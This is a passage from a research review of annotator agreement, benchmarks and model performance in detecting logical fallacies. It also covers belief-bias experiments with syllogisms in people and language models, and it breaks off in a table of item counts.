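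The experts worked in five rounds of 60, 120, 180, 360 and 720 posts. In each round they annotated alone and then discussed every difference. They corrected a label if one of them had made a mistake or stopped paying attention, and kept the differing labels if both readings still seemed reasonable. The process took about 380 person-hours.

On the finished dataset, gamma was 0.62 for locating spans and 0.54 for classifying them. The gap between agreement before and after discussion narrowed from round to round as the experts came to read posts more alike. But agreement after discussion stayed between 0.6 and 0.7 for locating spans and between 0.5 and 0.6 for classifying them. Practice and discussion should have further reduced any disagreement caused by carelessness, so this is decent evidence that many of the remaining differences were real differences of interpretation. Two people who had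 never worked together and didn't discuss the posts would probably agree less.

Ramponi and colleagues conclude that locating fallacies was the main difficulty, because agreement fell only a little when annotators also had to choose a type. Agreement on classification was highest for doubt and slogans (both 0.71) and lowest for cherry picking (0.34) and vagueness (0.37). An annotator can spot a slogan from the text alone, but has to know what evidence the writer left out to recognize cherry picking.

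FAINA's most common label is loaded language (2,484 of 11,064 spans), meaning words with strong emotional overtones. FAINA also labels slogans and flag waving, which MAFALDA omits because they are not arguments. Loaded language can appear in an argument with no faulty inference, so a good score on FAINA is weak evidence that a system detects non sequiturs.

Like the competition, the dataset keeps the two experts' labels separate, because merging them would erase differences in interpretation that remained after discussion. One expert marked 147 false analogies and the other marked 92. With two gold standards, a system gains no advantage from matching how often either expert marks fallacies.

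### Writing out the faulty premise

The name of a fallacy does not explain what went wrong in a particular argument, so Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *MISSCI*, had annotators write the false premise that the argument needs. They found 184 arguments in which a false health claim cites a real scientific publication through HealthFeedback, a website where scientists help check medical claims.

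One such claim is that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The cited study found that chloroquine, a related drug, reduced infection in cell cultures with SARS-CoV-1, a different coronavirus from the one that causes COVID-19. To get from the study to the claim, a reader has to assume that what works in cells works in people, and that the two viruses respond alike. The annotators write out both assumptions and label the first a fallacy of composition, which treats what is true of a part as true of the whole, and the second a false equivalence.

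The 184 arguments contain 435 gaps of this kind, an average of 2.4 each. When at least two annotators found the same gap, their agreement on its type had an alpha of 0.520. Three annotators completed 70 of the arguments, and on those each person found 72.5% of the gaps on average. Annotators therefore disagree both by giving the same gap different types and by overlooking gaps that others notice, and the alpha measures only the first kind of disagreement.

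The written premises also show when annotators disagree only about a fallacy's name. Another claim, that COVID-19 vaccines hinder DNA repair, cites a study of the virus's spike protein. One annotator may write that the virus and vaccine proteins behave alike, which is a false equivalence. Another may write a premise that says "spike protein" without distinguishing the two, which is an ambiguity. Either premise would complete the argument, and reading them shows that both annotators noticed the same fault. Glockner and colleagues list such fallacies as interchangeable and conclude that an argument has a clear fallacy type only once someone has written out a specific premise.

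Their results for GPT-4 fit this conclusion. When GPT-4 had to supply the premise itself, its first choice of type was acceptable for 31.7% of the gaps. When given the annotators' premise, it named the type correctly 73.8% of the time. But the annotators had written each premise with a type in mind, so the wording may have revealed the type in some cases.

This method requires someone who knows the cited study, and here the fact-checkers supplied that knowledge. All of the claims in the dataset are false, and annotators who know this will look for a bad premise. Without accurate claims, the dataset can't show how often they would find a bad premise where none is needed. The person making the claim may also never have accepted the premise that annotators write. Someone who only skimmed the chloroquine study, for example, may not have known that the experiments used cells, and so may never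 have assumed that results in cells apply to people.

### Ways to reduce disagreement

Other projects try to raise agreement by leaving annotators less to decide. *Illuminating Logical Fallacies with the CAMPFIRE Corpus* (Blodgett, Bonial et al., Linguistic Annotation Workshop 2025) provides litmus tests for 25 types of fallacy. A program first divides the text into clauses, so annotators don't have to choose spans. They then check whether the text contains the elements that a type requires. A slippery slope, for example, requires a person or group, a first event, and a second event that the first supposedly leads to.

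Three annotators with training in linguistics applied the tests to three documents with 194 clauses or similar units. Kappa for each pair ranged from 0.69 to 0.86, which is high for this task. But most clauses contain no fallacy, and when Blodgett and colleagues left out those that both annotators had considered free of fallacies, kappa on the choice of label fell to between 0.47 and 0.72. This measure is harsh because it discards real agreement, but it better reflects whether people recognize the same fallacies. The agreed labels for the three documents include only 14 fallacies, so a few changed answers could have moved either range considerably.

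The tests may also change what the labels mean. For a slippery slope, both events must be intentional, and the argument must present the second as a more extreme version of the first and the first as an indirect cause of the second. Annotators don't have to judge how likely the second event is. Suppose a resident warns that if the council lets one factory dump waste in the river, it will soon have to let every factory do so. This warning passes every test even if it is well founded because the law obliges the council to treat all factories alike. Annotators could therefore agree perfectly on the label without having judged the inference.

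Blodgett and colleagues also tried to include only fallacies that annotators can recognize without outside knowledge. They narrowed the straw man type, for example, because spotting a misstated position requires knowing the real one. Some of the gain in agreement may therefore come from leaving out hard cases.

Templates also constrain annotators by making them show which part of an argument fills each slot in a fallacy's definition. Helwe and colleagues completed one for every label in MAFALDA. The template for hasty generalization has slots for the sample, the population and the conclusion. In "I met two aggressive dogs, so all dogs must be aggressive", the sample is the two dogs and the population is all dogs. Other annotators can then dispute how a particular slot was filled, although the project did not measure whether templates raised agreement.

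Good arguments can also fit a fallacy's template. The template for an appeal to fear is roughly "if not A, something terrible will happen, so A". The advice to wear a mask on public transport during a pandemic because you could otherwise get infected fits this template, and the MAFALDA guidelines accept it as valid. But they classify the advice to wear a tinfoil hat for protection against mind control as a fallacy, because the hat offers no such protection. This is an objection to the premise, and the guidelines correctly state elsewhere that a false premise does not make an argument fallacious. The two arguments have much the same structure, so the different verdicts rest on how plausible people find the premises.

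Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024), in *CoCoLoFa*, reversed the usual procedure by asking people to write fallacies. They recruited 143 crowd workers to comment on news articles and assigned each comment one of eight fallacies or none. GPT-4 suggested revisions to each draft and supplied an example. Workers could not paste GPT-4's text, and they followed its suggestions completely in only 3% of comments. The dataset contains 7,706 comments on 648 articles. The assigned category serves as the gold label, so the project did not need annotators to agree on one.

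Two linguists who checked 237 of the comments did not always see the fallacy that the writer intended. One linguist's average kappa with the assigned labels was 0.57, and the other's was 0.46. Between the two linguists it was 0.47, compared with 0.38 on a sample of older Reddit comments. They disagreed mostly about whether a comment was fallacious, and less often about the type of fallacy. For example, one comment argued that the majority should guide lawmakers because that is what democracy is about. Both linguists saw an appeal to authority, but one considered it a legitimate way to explain democracy and the other called it a fallacy.

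They agreed least on hasty generalization, with a kappa of 0.21. Blodgett and colleagues note that the original annotators of the Reddit comments had also done poorly on this type, at 0.38. The annotators of the health claims, by contrast, seldom found another type that fit a hasty generalization equally well. Glockner and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the fact-checkers usually pointed out when a study had too few observations. An online comment rarely includes the facts needed to decide whether a sample is large enough.

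Fallacies written to order may also be easier to detect than those in ordinary text. Yeh and colleagues trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on some of their comments, and it reached an F1 of 0.86 on others. They also tested it on 500 real comments by New York Times readers, which one of the linguists had labeled. F1 fell to 0.53, or to 0.28 if only the eight assigned types counted as fallacies.

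On that narrower count, precision fell from 0.83 to 0.18. Part of this drop may be because fallacies are presumably rarer in newspaper readers' comments than in the test comments written to order, 60% of which contain fallacies. But rarity does not explain why recall also fell, from 0.89 to 0.64. Either the real fallacies were less obvious or the linguist applied a different standard from the crowd workers.

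### Telling errors from real variation

An agreement score does not show which disagreements are mistakes. FAINA's experts decided this by discussing their disagreements, which may favor whoever argues more confidently. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more formal procedure for a related task, natural language inference. In this task, an annotator decides whether a hypothesis is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral), given a premise.

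In a study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, four annotators labeled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same annotators read everyone's explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own explanation.

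In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum price. A third chose contradiction because the price in the premise is 5 or 6 cents, and the fourth chose entailment. In the second round, all four rejected the explanation for entailment. The annotator who had chosen contradiction also rejected their own explanation, although two of the other three accepted it. The rule therefore keeps only neutral, whereas a majority vote of the other annotators would also have kept contradiction.

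Before the second round, the 500 items had 878 different labels, or 1.76 each. Annotators then rejected 129 of these as errors when judging their own labels, which left 1.5 per item. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50, and to 0.69 when the other annotators' verdicts decided which labels to keep. Some of that rise is built into the method, because removing labels that people reject tends to leave the ones they agree on. The large number of labels that annotators kept is more informative. However, these items are not typical, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew them from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

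Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed the same data using two definitions of error. When they counted labels that departed from the consensus as errors, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. When they instead counted labels that the annotator later rejected, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. We would expect these results if much of the disagreement was defensible. The evidence is partly circular, though, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the pattern of annotations.

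They also found that some annotators rejected their own labels far more readily than others did, so the number of errors this procedure finds depends on how self-critical the annotators are. The procedure also misses errors that annotators stand by.

A similar procedure could work for fallacies. Annotators would write out the missing premise as their explanation and return to it later. This would take a lot of time, since each annotator spent about 41 hours on the 500 inference items, which are much shorter than most arguments.

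### Labels made by models

Model judges are a much cheaper source of labels. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) used two, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, to check 23,981 model-written responses for ad hominem attacks, whataboutism (answering a claim by pointing to some other wrongdoing) and red herrings (changing the subject to something irrelevant). Kappa between the judges was 0.87 for ad hominem, 0.84 for whataboutism and 0.68 for red herrings.

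The first two figures are higher than nearly all the human ones, but the material was unusually easy to judge. Models had written the responses on request, and about a third named the fallacy they contained, so a judge could often find the answer in the text. The judges agreed least about red herrings, the type that MAFALDA's annotators had dropped as too vague.

Kanke had no human labels for comparison and warns that agreement between the judges shows only that they are consistent.

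## Benchmarks and shared tasks on fallacy detection

The task was easy for Kanke's judges because many of the responses included the name of their own fallacy. Words that occur more often in fallacious examples than in others can also reveal a benchmark's answers, though less obviously. A detector that has learned those words can score well without examining any inference. Knowing where the text came from and who rewrote it therefore helps in interpreting a benchmark score.

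### Touché's Reddit arguments

Touché's fallacy task uses a dataset of Reddit comments that Saumya Sahai, Oana Balalau and Roxana Horincar published in 2021. A comment often makes little sense outside its thread, so Touché provides a "base" version that adds the missing context. In the sample comment about Hondas, "my buddy had a Civic" becomes "my friend had a Honda Civic", and the argument stays the same.

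Touché also provides an "enhanced" version, whose rewriter used the gold label to make the reasoning pattern explicit. For example, a commenter in the base version says that every Honda they have been around has been a headache. In the enhanced version, the same commenter calls two bad cars "all the proof anyone needs" and every Honda on the road "a ticking time bomb".

Touché (2026) ranks systems separately for the two versions. The table shows selected results, with the share of each kind of argument that each system flagged as fallacious.

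| System | Text | Fallacious arguments flagged | Other arguments flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning run (team grtsh) | Base | 78.3% | 16.9% | 0.807 |
| RoBERTa-large | Base | 67.0% | 19.5% | 0.737 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Base | 65.2% | 17.8% | 0.736 |
| Organizers' baseline | Base | 77.4% | 77.1% | 0.460 |
| Winning run (team Seals-NLP) | Enhanced | 96.5% | 5.1% | 0.957 |
| RoBERTa-large | Enhanced | 92.2% | 6.8% | 0.927 |
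| Word counts, support vector machine | Enhanced | 88.7% | 11.9% | 0.884 |
| Word counts, logistic regression | Enhanced | 93.9% | 18.6% | 0.875 |
| Organizers' baseline | Enhanced | 93.9% | 87.3% | 0.438 |

On base text, the winner classified 188 of the 233 test arguments correctly and the runner-up 176. With so few arguments, each system's accuracy has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so the order of the systems in the middle of the ranking means little. Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, is the most recent model named in the rankings. It got 172 arguments right, the same number as RoBERTa-large, a far smaller model from 2019 that a team had trained for the task.

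These scores are respectable because Touché's non-fallacious arguments all look like fallacies, so a system can't succeed just by detecting that a comment cites an authority or predicts a disaster.

The organizers' baseline, the language model from the worked example on F1, did much worse. It flagged 77.4% of the fallacious arguments, but it also wrongly flagged 77.1% of the others (a recall of 0.229 for that class). A flag from this system is therefore almost no evidence of a fallacy, since fallacious arguments make up 49.4% of both the test set and the arguments it flagged.

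This baseline is a poor basis for generalizing about language models. It labeled about 100 of the 115 fallacious arguments "slippery slope", although only 15 were. That looks more like the result of a poor prompt or a very weak model than a typical failure of reasoning. Gemma 4 wrongly flagged only 17.8% of the non-fallacious arguments.

### Labels hidden in the vocabulary

Every team that submitted systems for both versions did much better on enhanced text. RoBERTa-large made 61 errors on the base version and 17 on the enhanced one. Some improvement is expected because the rewriting changes the arguments as well as their wording. For example, an enhanced comment claiming that two bad cars prove every Honda ever made is unreliable makes a worse argument than one calling the brand overrated, and a careful human reader would also find it easier to label.

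The results of the two word-count classifiers suggest that much of the improvement has a simpler cause, namely differences in vocabulary. Both classifiers use TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives less weight to words that are common across all texts. In its usual form, TF-IDF ignores word order, so it represents "the premises support the conclusion" and "the conclusion supports the premises" almost identically. A classifier then learns which words are more frequent in fallacious examples. It can't check whether a conclusion follows, yet the better of the two classified 206 of the 233 enhanced arguments correctly, a better result than any system achieved on base text.

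The most likely explanation is that the rewriter knew the label and kept using the same phrases. Fallacious comments would get words like "proof", "every single" and "once and for all", and the others would get more careful language. The same seems to have happened with the types of fallacy. On enhanced text, one team named the type correctly for 114 of the 115 fallacious arguments, and a word-count classifier had a macro F1 of 0.954. The best score for naming the type on base text was 0.859.

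This isn't yet proof that the rewriting introduced the telltale words, because nobody submitted a word-count classifier for detection on the base version. If one scored 0.88 there too, the words were already in the original Reddit comments. That seems unlikely, since a trained RoBERTa-large scored only 0.737, but the comparison would be easy to run and would settle the question.

Researchers could test whether the stronger systems also depend on vocabulary by adding the emphatic phrases from the enhanced text to good arguments, as in "That's all the proof anyone needs: the recall covered every car in the lineup." They could also tone down the fallacious comments without improving their support. A detector that judges the inference should keep its score, while one that relies on phrasing would flag the good arguments and miss the bad ones. Until someone runs this test, the base scores are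 the better guide to how well systems find fallacies, although they come from tidied text rather than the comments people posted.

### FadeIT's Italian posts

The FadeIT competition used social media posts that were unaltered except for placeholders for user names, links and contact details. Seven teams trained on 1,152 posts from FAINA and submitted 25 sets of predictions for the remaining 288. Ramponi and Tonelli report a best micro F1 of 56.39 out of 100 for naming all the fallacy types in a post.

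This score and Touché's 0.807 measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that detection works far worse in Italian. A Touché system makes one yes-or-no decision per argument, and random guessing gets about half of them right. Guessing would do much worse in FadeIT, where a system has to choose any number of labels from a list of 20. FadeIT also ranks systems by micro F1, which mostly reflects common types such as loaded language, while Touché gives its two classes equal weight.

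Averaging over two experts who disagree also lowers FadeIT's scores. For the post about an American study of a virus mutation, one expert's labels were appeal to authority, evading the burden of proof, hasty generalization and vagueness. The other expert's were appeal to authority, doubt and vagueness. Suppose that a system reproduces the first expert's four labels exactly:

- Against the first expert, its F1 is 1.
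- Against the second, two of its four labels are right and it finds two of the three expected labels, so F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 3) = 0.57.
- The average is 0.79.

The best single answer for this post gives all five labels that either expert used, and it scores only 0.82. A system that gives one set of labels per post therefore can't get a perfect score. The organizers' baselines produce a separate set for each expert.

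The winning team, TiGRO, trained an encoder, a language model that labels text rather than writing it, on the post labels and the exact spans together. The best prompted system came fourth with a micro F1 of 49.71. It used an OpenAI model from the GPT-5 family, released in the second half of 2025, and showed it training posts similar to the one it was labeling.

Ramponi and Tonelli see this as confirmation that the task is difficult for large language models. But the trained encoders had over a thousand examples to learn these two experts' habits from, including how readily each called a phrase loaded, while the prompted system had only a handful. The prompted system also had the best macro F1, at 36.75 against TiGRO's 33.35, because it did better on rare types such as slippery slope and causal oversimplification, where the encoders had few examples to learn from. A reader who cares mainly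 about faulty inferences might reasonably prefer the prompted system.

Systems did worse when they had to mark the words that express each fallacy. The team PuDy, which had trained its system to accept more general labels, came first with 50.92 when slightly too general labels earned half credit. When only the exact type counted, its score fell to 31.97 and TiGRO led with 42.13. Only one team relied on prompting for this subtask, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. It scored 27.71 under half-credit scoring, below the better of the organizers' two baselines.

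### Sound sentences flagged as fallacious

The Touché baseline flagged nearly everything, and much better models also flag too much, though to a lesser degree. *Socrates or Smartypants* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on SMARTYPAT-BENCH, a collection of 502 posts from a Reddit forum for deliberately bad science questions. One post reads, "Why do meteors always land in craters?" The joke reverses cause and effect, and the researchers wrote it out as an argument: we always find meteors in craters, therefore craters cause meteors.

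The collection draws on the 2,500 posts with the most votes out of about 251,000. Unsuitable posts were removed, and two annotators independently labeled the rest with 14 fallacy types, then settled their differences. Over a third of the labels are "false premise", which concerns soundness rather than validity, and another 30% are equivocation, mostly puns. For comparison, the collection also includes 502 ordinary sentences of similar length, taken from large collections of web text and checked for logical errors.

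The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025. They missed almost none of the fallacies, but all of them flagged many of the ordinary sentences. F1 for detection ranged from 0.845 to 0.934. Since the two halves of the test are equal in size and the models missed so little, it is possible to work out roughly what those scores mean. If a model catches all 502 fallacies and has an F1 of 0.845, then

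0.845 = 2 × 502 / (2 × 502 + false alarms)

which gives about 184 false alarms, or 37% of the ordinary sentences. An F1 of 0.934 implies about 71, or 14%. These are upper estimates, because every missed fallacy would leave room for fewer false alarms.

One of the false alarms was a sentence telling beginners that "it is best to begin with a flat board". Claude 3.7 labeled it an accident fallacy, which means applying a general rule to a case where it does not hold. But "it is best" already leaves room for exceptions, and the sentence is hardly an argument, since it gives no reason for the advice. The test therefore shows that models report fallacies where there is no inference, but it is weaker evidence of how they treat good arguments. Touché's look-alikes are better suited to testing that.

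Xu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, overanalyze and so raise more false alarms. Their scores only partly support this. DeepSeek V3, a non-reasoning model, had the highest F1 (0.934), well ahead of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek R1. Claude 3.7 scored 0.873 without extended thinking and 0.863 with it, a negligible difference. But OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.891, higher than the non-reasoning models GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. These mixed results don't establish that reasoning itself causes the false alarms.

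Reasoning models tended to do better at naming the fallacy. A model could list several types, and a correct label added 1 point if listed first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, while a wrong label subtracted the same amount. This rule favors short lists. One correct label scores 1, but adding two wrong labels after it lowers the score to 1 − 1/2 − 1/3, or about 0.17. Xu and colleagues note that Grok-2 did well partly because it named few types, and o3-mini, which had the best total, gave the fewest labels.

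They also generated new fallacies from formal rules written in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The rule for the fallacy of composition, for example, requires a part with some property and a whole without it, such as a chimney that survives a fire and a building that doesn't. A language model supplies the facts, a program checks that they fit the rule, and a model then turns them into a sentence. Models identified the type of fallacy much more reliably in these sentences than in the Reddit posts. Averaged over the types, GPT-4o chose the right label 87% of the time for the generated sentences and 41% for the posts. The 41% is a rough figure because some types had only three posts, but the gap was wide for all nine models. Sentences built on a template may be easier to match to a label, just as Yeh and colleagues' made-to-order fallacies were easier to detect than real ones.

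### Cue words and minimal pairs

A model can appear to understand arguments by picking up on cue words. In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined a test in which each item gives a reason, a claim and two possible unstated premises, and the system must choose the premise that connects the reason to the claim. BERT got 77% right, only three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao found that words such as "not" occurred more often in the correct premises, and that such cues explained BERT's success. They then added a second version of each item, with the claim negated so that the other premise became correct. Every cue word now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers, and BERT's accuracy dropped to about the level of guessing.

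In *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Singh (2026) applied a similar idea to training. Counterfactual augmentation adds pairs of examples that differ as little as possible but have opposite labels, so that a model can't tell them apart by topic or tone. GPT-4 wrote 703 such pairs, which were then checked by hand. One pair begins "He hasn't eaten in 12 hours, so he" and continues either "is probably hungry" or "must be a terrible guitar player".

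Singh trained DeBERTa, a variant of BERT, on CoCoLoFa's news comments, with and without the pairs. The test used 150 fallacious and 150 good arguments, mostly from Reddit. About 60% of the good arguments contained words or phrases that often accompany fallacies, such as "experts say" or "therefore". Singh also tried two Llama models from 2024 with different instructions.

| Detector | Training or instruction | Good arguments flagged | Fallacies missed |
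|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | CoCoLoFa only | 64.0% | 16.0% |
| DeBERTa | CoCoLoFa and the pairs | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| DeBERTa | CoCoLoFa and three copies of the pairs | 26.7% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "VALID" or "FALLACY"? | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Does this have a logical fallacy? | 54.0% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | "VALID" or "FALLACY"? | 18.7% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Does this have a logical fallacy? | 74.0% | 0.0% |

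Without the pairs, DeBERTa had an F1 of 67.7% on this test, barely above the 66.7% that a program would get by flagging everything. On CoCoLoFa's own test comments, the same model had an F1 of 86.2%. Adding the pairs raised that only to 86.6%, so the usual benchmark score barely reflected the improvement. The original model wrongly flagged an argument that multiple studies show exercise is good for the heart, "therefore I should start going to the gym more often". After training on the pairs, the model accepted it.

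The pairs clearly reduced false alarms, but perhaps partly by teaching a new cue. In the guitar example, the good argument uses "probably" where the bad one uses "must". In another pair, the good argument attributes a plant's death to a lack of sunlight, while the bad one contains the inference that the plant died after someone played rock music, "so the music must have killed it". One of the fallacies in the test ends with the conclusion that some vitamins "must have cured me". If this pattern is common in the 703 pairs, a model could learn to flag "must". This would catch some real overclaiming, but it would also flag good arguments with firm conclusions. A word-count classifier trained on the pairs would show how well vocabulary alone separates good arguments from bad ones, just as it would for Touché.

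Singh reports other limits. Each model was trained only once, and results can vary between training runs. The improved model still flagged reasonable worries about a study's funding as *ad hominem* attacks. Some of its errors are debatable, because two annotators who labeled 60 of the test arguments disagreed about cases like "Sally doesn't believe in God, so she must be an atheist" (kappa = 0.77).

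For the Llama models, the instruction mattered more than model size. The smaller model wrongly flagged 9.3% of good arguments when told to choose between "valid" and "fallacy", and 54% when asked only whether there was a fallacy. With four worked examples, two of each kind, the two models wrongly flagged 20.7% and 34%. This fits Xu and colleagues' suggestion that a task about fallacies biases models towards finding them. But the instructions also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that this bias caused the difference.

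With the better instruction, both Llama models beat the improved DeBERTa. Singh argues that a trained detector is more dependable because it needs no instruction. This is a fair point when members of the public type their own questions into a chatbot, but a developer who builds a fallacy checker writes the instruction once and can use the better one.

### Patterns for naming fallacies

Researchers can describe in the prompt what each fallacy looks like instead of retraining a model. Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino extracted such descriptions in *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) from LOGIC, a dataset that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2022. LOGIC contains 2,449 short examples of 13 fallacy types, mostly from educational quizzes. Every example is fallacious, so the dataset tests only whether a system can name the type.

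The extraction has two steps. Llama 3.3 70B first explains why each training example commits its fallacy. Then, for each fallacy type, OpenAI's o4-mini reads the examples and explanations and writes a few patterns that keep the phrases that signal the fallacy but replace the subject matter with placeholders. For an appeal to popularity, one pattern is roughly "because many people believe X, X must be true". The final prompt lists the patterns for every type.

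All six models tested, from 2024 and 2025, did better with the patterns. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 72.2% for o4-mini and from 62.7% to 73.2% for GPT-4o. o4-mini reached the highest accuracy, 74.2%, with patterns, examples and explanations together.

Some of this gain probably comes from learning LOGIC's conventions. LOGIC classifies slippery slopes as "hasty generalization", and shifting the burden of proof and moving the goalposts as "intentional fallacy". A model that recognizes a slippery slope will therefore choose the wrong label unless the prompt indicates this convention. The patterns indicate some of these conventions, because Papadopulos and colleagues separately extracted patterns for frequent subtypes that the first attempt had missed.

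Other errors come from examples that fit more than one type. In one, a doctor defends a drug by saying it has been standard practice in the department for years, with satisfying results. The gold label is irrelevant authority, but o4-mini's first choice was an appeal to popularity, which is also reasonable. When o4-mini could name the five closest patterns, its first choice matched the gold label for 66.7% of examples, and one of its first two did for 75.1%. A scheme like MAFALDA's, which accepts several labels, would presumably also accept the first choice in some of the examples where only the second matched.

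Papadopulos and colleagues also compared ways of choosing examples for the prompt. With one random example per type, o4-mini's accuracy was 63.6%. It rose to 70.2% when a program picked the training example of each type closest to the test sentence, and to 68.2% when the program masked content words before comparing sentences. So most of the benefit did not require a shared topic. However, masked sentences still contain phrases such as "every time" and "therefore", which can signal either an argument's structure or just its typical wording.

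Long lists of fallacies are harder still. In *Follow My Lead*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose among 232 types, using one example of each. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2024 and 2025, labeled 42% to 44% of the examples correctly, while random guessing would get less than 0.5% right. Many of the types overlap. For example, an appeal to anger is also an appeal to emotion, so an example of either could fit both labels.

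Wang and colleagues then broke each definition into yes-or-no questions, which helped Claude but made the other two models worse. Adding a chart of fallacies that models often confuse with each other brought Claude to 62.9%, Gemini to 52.2% and GPT-4o to 47.8%. But they built the chart from the models' mistakes on the same 232 examples, so it may have steered the models toward the right answers. Testing on new examples would give a fairer estimate.

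### Tests on other datasets

A detector that has learned to recognize faulty reasoning should still work when the source of the text changes. Yeh and colleagues' BERT model did poorly when moved from commissioned comments to real ones, and Singh's first DeBERTa model did poorly on Reddit. Papadopulos and colleagues used o4-mini for all their tests of whether their patterns transferred from LOGIC's quiz examples to two other datasets.

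On the Reddit collection that Touché later drew on, o4-mini chose the correct label for 82.8% of the comments without patterns, with "no fallacy" as one of eight options. With LOGIC's patterns, it reached 84.7%, a gain of two comments in a test set of 105. Patterns extracted from the Reddit data itself did no better, so patterns made little difference here.

The other dataset consists of fallacies from televised US presidential debates between 1960 and 2016. On this dataset, LOGIC's patterns lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 67.3% to 65.5% but raised its macro F1 from 50.8 to 56.3. The two measures can move in opposite directions because 62.5% of the test examples are labeled emotional language. A program that always gave that label would be 62.5% accurate, so both of o4-mini's accuracies are only slightly better. The patterns seem to have improved results on the rarer types and worsened them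 on the common one.

Giving the model patterns from the debates themselves raised accuracy to 74.1%, and showing it the most similar training examples raised accuracy to 81.7%. Both methods give the model information about how this dataset's annotators used their labels. Papadopulos and colleagues suggest that similar examples help particularly with emotional language, which tends to use similar words. If so, the best score on the debates depends a good deal on vocabulary, which is arguably what the label for emotional language is about.

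They also tested patterns from Reddit and the debates on LOGIC, using only the fallacy types that the datasets share. Accuracy was between 87% and 91%, about as good as with LOGIC's own patterns. They take this as evidence that patterns transfer. However, they give no score for o4-mini without patterns on these easier subsets, so it isn't clear how much any of the patterns contributed.

A system may reason well and still score poorly on a test of this kind because it uses a label differently from the people who made the new dataset. A sister task, Touché's *Generalizability of Argument Identification in Context 2026* (2026), addresses this by giving systems each dataset's annotation guidelines along with the text. Systems must decide whether a sentence counts as an argument, including in datasets they have not seen before. A similar task for fallacies would make it easier to distinguish a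 detector that misjudges an inference from one that lacks the label's definition.

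## Controlled experiments that separate validity from believability

A syllogism is a short argument in which two premises and a conclusion relate three groups of things. Logic determines whether a syllogism is valid, so disputes over what a label means mostly disappear.

The four arguments about whales are syllogisms of the same four kinds used in experiments on the content effect. Someone who judges only the inference will accept valid arguments equally often whether or not the conclusion is believable, and the same goes for invalid ones.

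### Belief bias in people

The psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard published the best-known experiments of this kind in 1983. The table shows one set of their syllogisms and the share of all arguments of each type that participants accepted in the first experiment.

| | Believable: "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" | Unbelievable: "Some cigarettes are not addictive" |
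|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. (92% accepted) | No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. (46% accepted) |
| **Invalid** | No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. (92% accepted) | No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. (8% accepted) |

The four arguments combine two pairs of premises with two conclusions, so odd wording in one premise or conclusion can't explain the differences. The argument at the lower left is invalid because its premises would still be true if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world. Participants accepted such arguments as often as valid ones.

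Validity made a large difference to whether people accepted an argument only when the conclusion was unbelievable. One explanation is that people accept conclusions they already believe without much checking and examine the others more closely. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued in 2010 that a believable conclusion mainly makes people more willing to answer "valid" and does not change how well they reason.

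*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) was the first large comparison between people and language models on such problems. The researchers wrote new problems, so that the models could not have memorized the answers, and gave them to both people and models such as Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, which are now outdated.

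Unbelievable content had little effect on accuracy when the inference was easy. When told to suppose that puddles are bigger than seas, both people and models usually concluded that seas are smaller than puddles. On syllogisms, however, people and all the models were more accurate when a conclusion's validity matched its believability. The main error, as in the 1983 study, was accepting an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. The syllogisms that were difficult for people also tended to be difficult for models, even among syllogisms of the same kind.

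### Belief bias or a habit of answering "invalid"

Later models vary widely. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They compared accuracy on items where logic and belief agree (valid and believable, or invalid and unbelievable) with accuracy on items where they conflict. The table shows results for five of the models.

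| Model | Accuracy, logic and belief agree | Accuracy, logic and belief conflict | Valid arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | 16.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | 93.1% |

Llama 3.3 70B seems to have a severe belief bias, and Gemma 3 a puzzling bias against belief. But much of both gaps comes from the way Poddar and colleagues grouped the items. Half of the syllogisms use made-up words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and these went into the unbelievable group. The totals they report imply the following numbers of items:

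| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 18 | 58 |
| **Invalid** | 20 | 64 |

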